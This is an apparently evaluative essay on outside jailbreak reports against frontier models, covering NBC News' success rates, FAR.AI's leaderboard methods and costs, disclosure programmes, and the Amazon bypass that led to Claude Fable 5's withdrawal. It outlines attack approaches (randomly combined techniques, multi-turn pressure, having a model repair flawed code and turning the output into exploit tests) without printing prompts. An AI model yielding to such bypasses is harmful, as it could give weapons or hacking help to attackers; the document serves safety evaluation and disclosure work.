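OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It said they performed about as well as its o4-mini model on established tests of jailbreak resistance. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reported that Pliny announced a jailbreak within about a day of their release and listed methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware as topics it had unlocked.

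OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in the models, but Pliny posted publicly instead. With a hosted model, this would have given attackers time to use the bypass before OpenAI fixed it. Here it made less difference, because OpenAI couldn't fix copies that people had already downloaded. VX was the most serious of the four topics, but we can't tell from the topics alone whether the instructions would have worked.

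NBC News published much better evidence in October. Its journalists used one simple jailbreak on several OpenAI models and got hundreds of harmful responses, on subjects including explosives, chemical agents, disguising a biological weapon and building a nuclear bomb.

| OpenAI model | How often NBC News' jailbreak worked |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 97.2% (243 of 250) |
| o4-mini | 93% |
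| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 0% (none of 20) |

These results fit OpenAI's statement that the open models were about as robust as o4-mini, but both were close to defenceless against this jailbreak. A developer's claim that a new model matches an older one can therefore be true without being evidence that the new model is safe.

GPT-5 refused all 20 of NBC's requests, a good result but a small sample. A jailbreak that worked 14% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. The latest Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok models also refused NBC's questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but NBC tested only one jailbreak, so the results don't show whether any of these models could resist others.

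The result for GPT-5-mini was more worrying than its position in the table suggests, because ChatGPT switched people to this smaller model when they reached a usage limit. On a free account, the limit was ten messages in five hours. Testing GPT-5 alone would have made ChatGPT's safeguards look stronger than they were.

Many of NBC's requests were in scope, but others, such as how to defraud a bank, weren't, and the percentages combine the two. The method clearly worked broadly, but it is less certain that the answers were useful. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about bioweapons. Individual steps often seemed correct, but the model had apparently pulled them from different sources, and they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. Her review made the finding less alarming, and few reports by uninvited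 testers include an expert check of this kind.

NBC sent its findings to OpenAI after the company asked in August for vulnerability reports. OpenAI didn't dispute the findings. It replied that requests like NBC's broke its rules, that it might ban people who made them repeatedly, and that it was constantly improving its models. When the article appeared, OpenAI had apparently not fixed the jailbreak in several of the tested models. NBC withheld the prompt for that reason, which was responsible but meant that others couldn't reproduce the result.

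The MATS researcher's jailbreak also dates from September 2025. It took two to three hours to get it working reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models tried. In later tests on 23 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave fully harmful answers to every prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave none. Pliny separately developed a similar jailbreak for GPT-5.2. The researcher's post leaves out the prompt but gives the number of questions, the scoring rule and the results for each model, so readers can judge how broadly the jailbreak works without being able to use it.

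### Press releases and an unfixed loophole in 2026

AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company that sells automated red-teaming and guardrails, reported in *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026) that its researchers had got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 half an hour after its release on February 6. They said the model had given them detailed instructions for making sarin and smallpox virus. The company also said that an earlier attack on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken less than five minutes.

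The smallpox claim would be serious if true, because smallpox is clearly within the scope of Anthropic's biology safeguards and AIM Intelligence described the weakness as nearly universal. But its press release contained no excerpts from the answers, no assessment by a biologist, no success rate and no reply from Anthropic. Nobody appears to have reproduced the attack publicly. The MATS researcher's jailbreak failed every time on Opus 4.6, but that was a different attack, so it doesn't show that AIM Intelligence was wrong.

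The evidence about Gemini 3 Pro was even weaker. To show how badly the safeguards had failed, the researchers had the model write a satirical presentation about its own jailbreak. The presentation was good publicity and may show that the model was ignoring some of its instructions. But the task didn't involve weapons, so it isn't evidence of whether the model would have answered in-scope questions accurately.

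AIM Intelligence benefits commercially when people believe that models are easy to break. Its claims may still be true, and fast jailbreaks are quite believable because UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. But the press release would read much the same whether the company had found a general way to get accurate pathogen protocols or a few frightening paragraphs with mistakes in them.

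*Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article published in The Spokesman-Review, reported that the security firm LayerX had found a simple way to get Claude to attack a computer network. LayerX told Anthropic about the loophole, but it was still open weeks later.

The article suggests that closing the bypass could also have stopped companies from testing their own defences, which would be a reason to leave it open. If Anthropic left it open deliberately, LayerX had found a request that the company was willing to allow, and the argument should be about whether Anthropic ought to allow it. Anthropic's spokesperson instead said that Claude has many layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". That is a fair point if LayerX got a single answer from Claude, but it would be less convincing if LayerX completed a long attack without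 any other layer reacting. The article doesn't say how far the attack went.

### Claude Fable 5 and the models after it

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 had guardrails to ensure that nobody could use it to create cyberattacks, and that somebody had bypassed them within days. A reader's comment under the post credited Pliny with the bypass.

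Anthropic had claimed less than that, and its system card already included UK AISI's jailbreak for single offensive questions, so another bypass of that kind would have added little. A universal jailbreak that completed long hacking tasks would have been significant, but Schneier didn't specify in his short post which kind this was. Anthropic disputed one claimed jailbreak soon after the launch, and no outside body seems to have resolved the dispute. The Amazon report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal was a separate case involving an alleged narrow jailbreak.

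Pliny also claimed to have jailbroken xAI's Grok 4.5 and, in July 2026, to have an undisclosed technique that worked on all leading models. The Grok claim is plausible, since FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* tested four models that month and found Grok 4.5 far cheaper to jailbreak than the most secure models.

No developer or independent tester appears to have publicly verified Pliny's broader claim that a single technique works on every leading model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, but this doesn't rule out a method it didn't try. Such a technique would be remarkable, since developers use different classifiers and the MATS researcher's jailbreak failed against the newer Claude models. If Pliny demonstrated the technique privately to the developers, they could have fixed the vulnerability without telling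 anyone. For now, the claim is not evidence for or against any particular company's safeguards.

Also in July, the OECD's incident monitor recorded press reports that ChatGPT and other chatbots had given people detailed instructions for making biological weapons and poisons. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but didn't notify the authorities. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so its description of the instructions as "accurate" is weak evidence of their accuracy.

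If the summary is right, the refusals failed, but account monitoring worked at least partly, since OpenAI noticed the users through it. How much this helped depends on when OpenAI noticed them. Suspending an account after the second question could stop a project, but after the fiftieth the user may already have the information they wanted. A suspended user can also take the answers elsewhere, which makes the decision not to notify anyone harder to defend.

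### Why so few of these reports are confirmed

The evidence that would settle most of these disputes is dangerous to publish, because attackers could use the full prompt and answer. If testers withhold them, readers have to take the finding on trust. The obvious solution is for testers to show the evidence to the developer privately and have the developer confirm the finding.

Outsiders who find a jailbreak often can't report it to the developer, according to Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics had to go through the two companies' restrictive bounty programmes. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks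 from any vulnerability programmes they had.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. For Google's models, he and Gleave tried the in-product feedback buttons. These let them flag a single bad answer but not describe a method, and they received no acknowledgement.

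Google argues that disclosure programmes are unsuited to jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing out that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about what a fix requires, it could still acknowledge the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to the silence, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. A simpler explanation would be that too many reports arrive to answer, and both could be true.

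Old reports of bypasses are hard to check when developers don't disclose what they have changed. A MATS researcher found Grok models among the easiest to jailbreak in the autumn of 2025 but much more resistant in later tests. xAI may have fixed that particular jailbreak or strengthened its safeguards generally. Someone who tried to reproduce the original finding now would probably fail and might wrongly conclude that it had never been true.

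Even outsiders with good contacts at developers have limited influence. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee action. Both authors would like more freedom to publish, so they aren't neutral, but their complaint is consistent with the small number of public confirmations.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 works better. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. These terms should make disputes like the one over Fable 5's first days easier to resolve, but they don't apply to biology.

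### When a report counts against an adequacy claim

Most of the reports fail at least one of the three questions or give too little information to answer them.

| Report | In scope? | Accurate and useful? | Worked broadly? | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny on Claude Opus 4 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| FAR.AI on Opus 4, chemical weapon | No | Not shown | Reportedly | Not publicly |
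| FAR.AI on Opus 4, biology | Yes | Not published | Yes | Anthropic patched it |
| NBC News on OpenAI's models | Partly | Doubtful in ten answers checked | Yes | OpenAI didn't dispute it |
| AIM Intelligence on Gemini 3 Pro | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| AIM Intelligence on Opus 4.6 | Yes, for smallpox | Not shown | Claimed | No |
| LayerX on Claude | Unclear | Not shown | Not shown | Not publicly |
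| Pliny on Fable 5 | Unclear | Not shown | Not shown | No |

A striking screenshot can be consistent with a developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate. For example, if the claim concerns biological weapons, a screenshot of a model explaining how to make napalm doesn't contradict it in any of its usual forms. The answer might still be embarrassing, and the developer might be wrong to leave napalm out of its strongest safeguards, but that is a criticism of the scope.

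A confirmed in-scope bypass that works on many questions disproves a claim that no such jailbreak exists and provides a measurement of how hard one is to find. Because outsiders have no grey-box access, the developer can't reply that inside information made the search easier. If outsiders found a bypass in a week that hired testers had missed, the tests before launch were less thorough than they looked, which is a reason to doubt that the repaired version is sound.

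An outsider's bypass can also provide evidence about account monitoring, which commissioned tests usually can't. NBC's journalists got harmful answers from GPT-5-mini about half the time, and their article doesn't mention a ban. But they didn't report how many requests they sent or how many accounts they used, so this is only weak evidence that monitoring was slow. Testers could easily strengthen such evidence by reporting how many requests they sent and whether the developer warned or banned them.

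Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Such a group could use a jailbreak that took an expert 40 hours to find.

The number of reports is a poor guide to how easily a model can be jailbroken. People announce successful jailbreaks but rarely mention failed attempts, and famous models attract more attempts. A lack of reports is hard to interpret for the same reasons. No well-documented outside bypass of GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have appeared in the weeks after its November launch. But OpenAI itself had observed that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and it responded by adjusting what they refuse. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that this only partly solved the problem.

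## The same attacks run against rival models

If one tester breaks OpenAI's safeguards in six hours and another needs 40 hours to break Anthropic's, we can't tell whose are better, because the testers used different attacks, had different access and defined success differently. Comparing developers requires running the same attacks on all their models. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 with the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and published the results as a ranking called the AI Security Leaderboard.

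### How FAR.AI ran the tests

FAR.AI gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. FAR.AI sent all 1,500 to each model through its API, without seeing the safeguards' internals (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

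FAR.AI tested the attacks with 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half of the requests asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI started with eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those too, on the full 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

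An answer counted as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared checklist. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave explains that this strictness is necessary because OpenAI trains its models to give safe partial answers, so an answer that starts out helpfully may contain nothing dangerous.

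| Model | Random attacks that worked (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks that worked (of 500) | Requests answered without a jailbreak (of 360) | Average cost of finding a jailbreak at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 15 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Grok 4.5 had 448 universal jailbreaks and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 249. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which FAR.AI tested two weeks earlier, had none. Grok 4.5 was not clearly better than its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four domains.

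For the column on requests answered without a jailbreak, FAR.AI asked each question ten times. Grok answered 15 of the questions at least once, all from the technical half. No model answered a request that stated a harmful aim without a jailbreak. Gleave says that once an attack was in place, stating the aim made it barely harder to get an answer.

### What the counts and prices measure

Each of the 448 jailbreaks for Grok is one combination of techniques. Many combinations overlap, so there are fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, and a developer might stop dozens of the jailbreaks with one fix. The total also depends on how many attacks FAR.AI chose to run, which makes rates easier to interpret. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks worked, compared with 1.8% and 46% on Gemini.

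An attack counts as "universal" here even if it works in only one domain, as most of the random jailbreaks did. The expert's jailbreaks more often worked in three or more, which makes them more useful to an attacker whose project spans several domains. FAR.AI separated the domains because it thinks they attract different people, such as ransomware writers and bomb makers.

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. They imply that it spent about $3,700 on the random search for Grok and $5,000 on the one for Gemini. But an attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, for one purpose, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding a first jailbreak in a given domain, adjusting for near-duplicates. Excluding biology, where the random search found nothing on any model, the estimates ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok and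 from $307 to $581 for Gemini.

The estimated cost of a jailbreak can vary widely with the method used. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the cost of a hacking jailbreak for Grok at $24, while the second method puts it at $206. Neither figure includes the attacker's time or the work of building FAR.AI's software, so both are poor estimates of what a criminal would pay. They are better for ranking models, because the order stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions.

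The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, the highest this search could establish for any model on which it found nothing. FAR.AI gives the same figure for Grok 4.5 in biology. Breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in this way might cost $15,000 or $15 million, and one might be much harder to break than the other.

### What zero successes show

If a fraction p of the attacks that FAR.AI's software can assemble would work on a model, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than three in 1,000 of these attacks work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

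That is a low rate, but the software can assemble more than 100 million different attacks. If 0.3% of them worked, there would be at least 300,000 working jailbreaks. An attacker would need about 330 attempts on average to find one, which gives the $14,200 figure. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. That claim is too strong, because the calculation gives a lower limit on the average cost, and some attackers would spend less than the average. At a rate of 0.3%, about one attacker in seven would succeed within 50 attempts, for roughly $2,100.

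The 0.3% figure also applies only to attacks assembled at random. On Gemini, the expert's attacks worked about 25 times as often as the random ones. All 500 of the expert's attacks failed on the two strongest models too. This is useful extra evidence, but it reflects one person's choices and can't be extrapolated to other experts. Neither search provides an estimate for techniques outside the 67.

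When FAR.AI checked 600 answers by hand, its automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and marked 2.3% of the failures as successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes. If that rate held for every biology attack, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would typically score about 67% and fail the 75% test.

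The lack of biology jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though it probably isn't just a grading error. The expert's ten successes on Grok 4.3 show that an attack could reach 75%. Google also blocked nearly all of the plain biology requests before Gemini began to answer, but none of the plain hacking requests. Gleave's explanation is that developers started with biology and have had longer to improve those safeguards, and that harmless questions are easier to separate from dangerous ones in biology than in chemistry.

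Grading errors are also unlikely to explain the clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI. The hand check included 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review the team found no successful jailbreaks. These were older models, but if the graders had missed many successful jailbreaks, the check should have found some.

FAR.AI's history with the two companies is another reason for caution. It had already reported jailbreaks to Anthropic for Opus 4 and to OpenAI for GPT-5, and both companies had made fixes. Their newer safeguards may therefore do unusually well against FAR.AI's style of attack. That would be a real improvement, but another team with different methods might find more jailbreaks.

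### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's test and failed UK AISI's

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours. FAR.AI found none in the week after the model's launch. Both results can be correct because the two organisations set themselves different tasks.

FAR.AI wanted a test it could repeat on every developer's model, so it fixed its attacks in advance, tailored none to GPT-5.6, and excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses a model's responses to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work particularly well against the strongest safeguards, but running them on this scale would have cost too much. UK AISI's specialists, by contrast, were looking for weaknesses in one system, had grey-box access, and could adapt their attacks as often as they liked.

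The tasks also differed. FAR.AI asked for written answers, whereas some of UK AISI's jailbreaks let the model carry out long hacking tasks. A safeguard that is good at detecting dangerous answers could still miss an attack spread over hundreds of small steps. OpenAI had also worked to block UK AISI's jailbreaks before the July 9 launch, so the safeguards FAR.AI tested had already benefited from the institute's reports.

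Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break the safeguards of even the two strongest models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, in weeks. Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, more than ten times the six hours that UK AISI needed for GPT-5.5. The difference might roughly indicate how much inside access helps, although his estimate is informal and the attackers' skills may also differ.

FAR.AI's result is good evidence that people who reuse known techniques will struggle with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it shows little about how a skilled group would do after studying the model for a month.

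### Other comparisons between developers

Several other studies have each run a single method on models from different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly come out ahead, but the order of the other companies changes with the method.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) published scores from a Stanford project that runs the same safety benchmarks on many models. On HarmBench, which measures how well a model refuses harmful requests, GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Grok 4 scored 0.40. The models' averages over all five benchmarks differed much less. Grok 4 averaged 0.84, partly because the five included easier tests and one on social bias.

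Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared American and Chinese models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. They conclude on their results page, *A Safety Report*, that no model was safe more than 85% of the time under the worst attack. GPT-5.2 did best, at 82%, and they single out Grok 4.1 Fast and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 as especially weak.

Cisco, the network equipment company, tested what happens when an attacker keeps talking after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports results for 15 closed models from five developers. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% for single messages to 73% for conversations, and against GPT-5.4 it rose from a few percent to nearly 25%. Claude models stayed between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single messages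 but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%, so a ranking based only on single messages would have placed it too low.

Cisco's figures are consistent with FAR.AI's results of zero for Anthropic and OpenAI. If 15% of attacks succeed, a persistent attacker will get some answers, but that is very different from having a single attack that works on 75% of requests.

Results also depend on how much reasoning a model is set to do. Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst result in Cisco's study, 88%, when it answered without reasoning first. Turning reasoning on roughly halved that. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 with as much reasoning as the API allows, so at lower settings the model may be even more vulnerable than its ranking suggests.

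How Grok and Gemini rank against each other is less certain than how far both trail the leaders. The MATS researcher's jailbreak got complete answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro on at least a quarter of 179 requests, but from Grok 4.5 on no more than one. That result comes from a single jailbreak, compared with FAR.AI's 1,500, so FAR.AI's order is more credible overall, but an attacker who had only that jailbreak would much prefer Gemini. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's ranking, puts the newer Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models. SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards, or F5 may be measuring something else.

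UK AISI also compared developers' models, without naming the companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says that recent models from some developers took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. This tenfold difference in expert time is much smaller than FAR.AI's hundredfold difference in cost. Perhaps skilled attackers find all the models fairly easy to break, and the differences are greatest for people who rely on known techniques.

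The most recent comparison is a public tracker launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, which also hosted Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. Most of the tracker's 17 benchmarks concern other problems, such as attacks on the user, where Google's newest models did best. A company's place in one security ranking is therefore weak evidence of its place in another.

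### Agreement with the grades for documents

FAR.AI's ranking matches the document-based grades from SaferAI and the AI Safety Index, which both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Google DeepMind and then xAI. Companies that write better safety frameworks may also build better safeguards, perhaps because both take money and staff.

With only four companies, though, a match is not very surprising. FAR.AI couldn't separate the top two, so two of the 24 possible rankings fit its result, and a random ranking would match one time in twelve.

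The grades are also a poor measure of how much the developers' safeguards differ. The summer 2026 index put Google DeepMind only slightly behind OpenAI, and SaferAI scored the two equally on evidence for their safeguards, but FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for Google's model and none for OpenAI's.

### The Minimal Standard and its critics

Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if the developer has deployed reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discoverable attack built from the listed techniques reliably gets harmful help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that the standard is undemanding because other developers already use and have publicly described defences that would meet it. These defences include layered classifiers, like those OpenAI and Anthropic use, and tests against combinations of attacks.

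FAR.AI stresses that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use the results to decide which models need closer testing.

FAR.AI sent the full findings to the developers before publication. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Anthropic said the results reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't comment.

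Shah has a point about severity, because FAR.AI checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct or would have helped anyone. Earlier research found that a jailbreak can cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, although a newer study from Anthropic found that the loss almost disappears in recent models. Some of the 249 jailbreaks for Gemini may have produced confidently wrong answers, though it seems unlikely that all of them did. Google would still have to explain why two competitors' models resisted the same attacks.

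Developers also disagree about how serious jailbreaks are. Gleave says that one company will treat a universal jailbreak as an emergency while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap". This disagreement makes it harder to agree on a shared standard, but is also a good reason to have one.

A more serious weakness is that FAR.AI didn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Harmless questions do trigger safeguards in practice. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, its broad biology safeguards passed the question to a less capable model. The FORTRESS leaderboard from Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, handles this better by scoring both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests.

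FAR.AI's standard also sets the same minimum for every model, however dangerous. A safeguard that is adequate for a model with the skills of a mediocre chemist might be inadequate for one that can outperform most virologists. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to decide how much stronger safeguards should become as capabilities increase.

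Other organisations have proposed their own standards. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a benchmark based on how much worse a model behaves under attack than in normal use. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan for rigorously evaluating one system's safeguards. AISI's plan suits a developer defending a claim that its safeguards are adequate, while FAR.AI's approach suits a customer or regulator comparing several companies.

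Any fixed test also becomes easier over time because developers can train their safeguards on the listed techniques, and the four companies have seen the unredacted report. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard and test new models as they come out. Unless it also adds new attacks, a better score next year may only mean that developers have trained their safeguards on the old ones.

The first version leaves out open-weight models because FAR.AI hadn't decided what standard would be fair to them. FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release and never needed more than a few hours to break one. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that this model, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under a simple attack. Gleave expects that even if Google and SpaceXAI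 caught up with the leaders, people who want to misuse AI would move to models like this one.

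## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after an outside bypass report

Claude Fable 5 was one of two models that FAR.AI could not break in July 2026. A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to take it off the market because of a bypass that Amazon researchers found within two days of its launch. Neither Amazon nor the government published its evidence, and most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome.

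### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. In its launch post, Anthropic called the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release", and it later described them as the strongest it had ever applied to a model. An outside count supports the comparison with earlier models. 0DIN held 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7.

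*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) is the fullest independent chronology and draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people on various sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. According to people familiar with Amazon, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

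Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The article doesn't mention whether they had found bypasses of their own. It is also unclear why Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested the model. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Fortune could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to do so.

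On Friday, shortly after 5 p.m. in Washington, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models. Bloomberg News obtained a copy. Anthropic now needed government approval to make the models available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. it had therefore switched off both models for everyone.

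All sides agree on that much. They disagree about what happened earlier on Friday and about how serious the bypass was.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic and people close to it | The administration |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models and no details of the threat | Officials had already spent hours trying to persuade it to withdraw Fable 5 |
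| Response | Anthropic explained that the bypass was simple and showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems | The chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
| Severity | The bypass was narrow and exposed minor, known flaws | The bypass opened the way to a "cyber weapon" |

The administration's public case comes mainly from David Sacks, a Trump adviser, who posted it on X the next day. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). He also objected to Anthropic's public defence that the jailbreak wasn't serious, saying that neither the government nor the "trusted partner" that found it agreed (New Kerala, 2026). Amazon has not said publicly whether that is its view. Its spokesperson said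 only that governments often ask it about security risks.

The two accounts of Friday are more compatible than they seem. If Anthropic spent the calls arguing that there was nothing to fix, officials could reasonably have seen that as a refusal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

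The bypass was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were unhappy that Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with Mythos access, which included a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The order is therefore weaker evidence of how severe the bypass was than it would have been if Anthropic and the government had been on good terms.

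Talks in Washington broke off on June 16 without a result. On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to return to some American organisations that it trusted. MeriTalk, a trade publication, describes them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said, in a post quoted by the broadcaster CNA, that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

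### What the Amazon researchers found

The best independent description of the unpublished report is by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's bug bounty. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and nobody chosen by the government has published a competing account.

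According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got it to repair the code. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. The result could interest an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Moussouris considers the exercise ordinary defensive work and doesn't think it was a bypass.

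Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The company had left this out of its statement on the night of the shutdown. Anthropic still maintains that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work".

That description is a little too generous by Anthropic's own standards. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. The company rates fixing simple or known flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, though the classifiers block some of these requests as a safety margin. Most of what Amazon found belongs in those two categories. But Anthropic rates exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A short demonstration that a flaw is real may be far from a usable attack, and defenders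 need such demonstrations to check their repairs, but this one output still looks like something the safeguards were supposed to stop.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, the company found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

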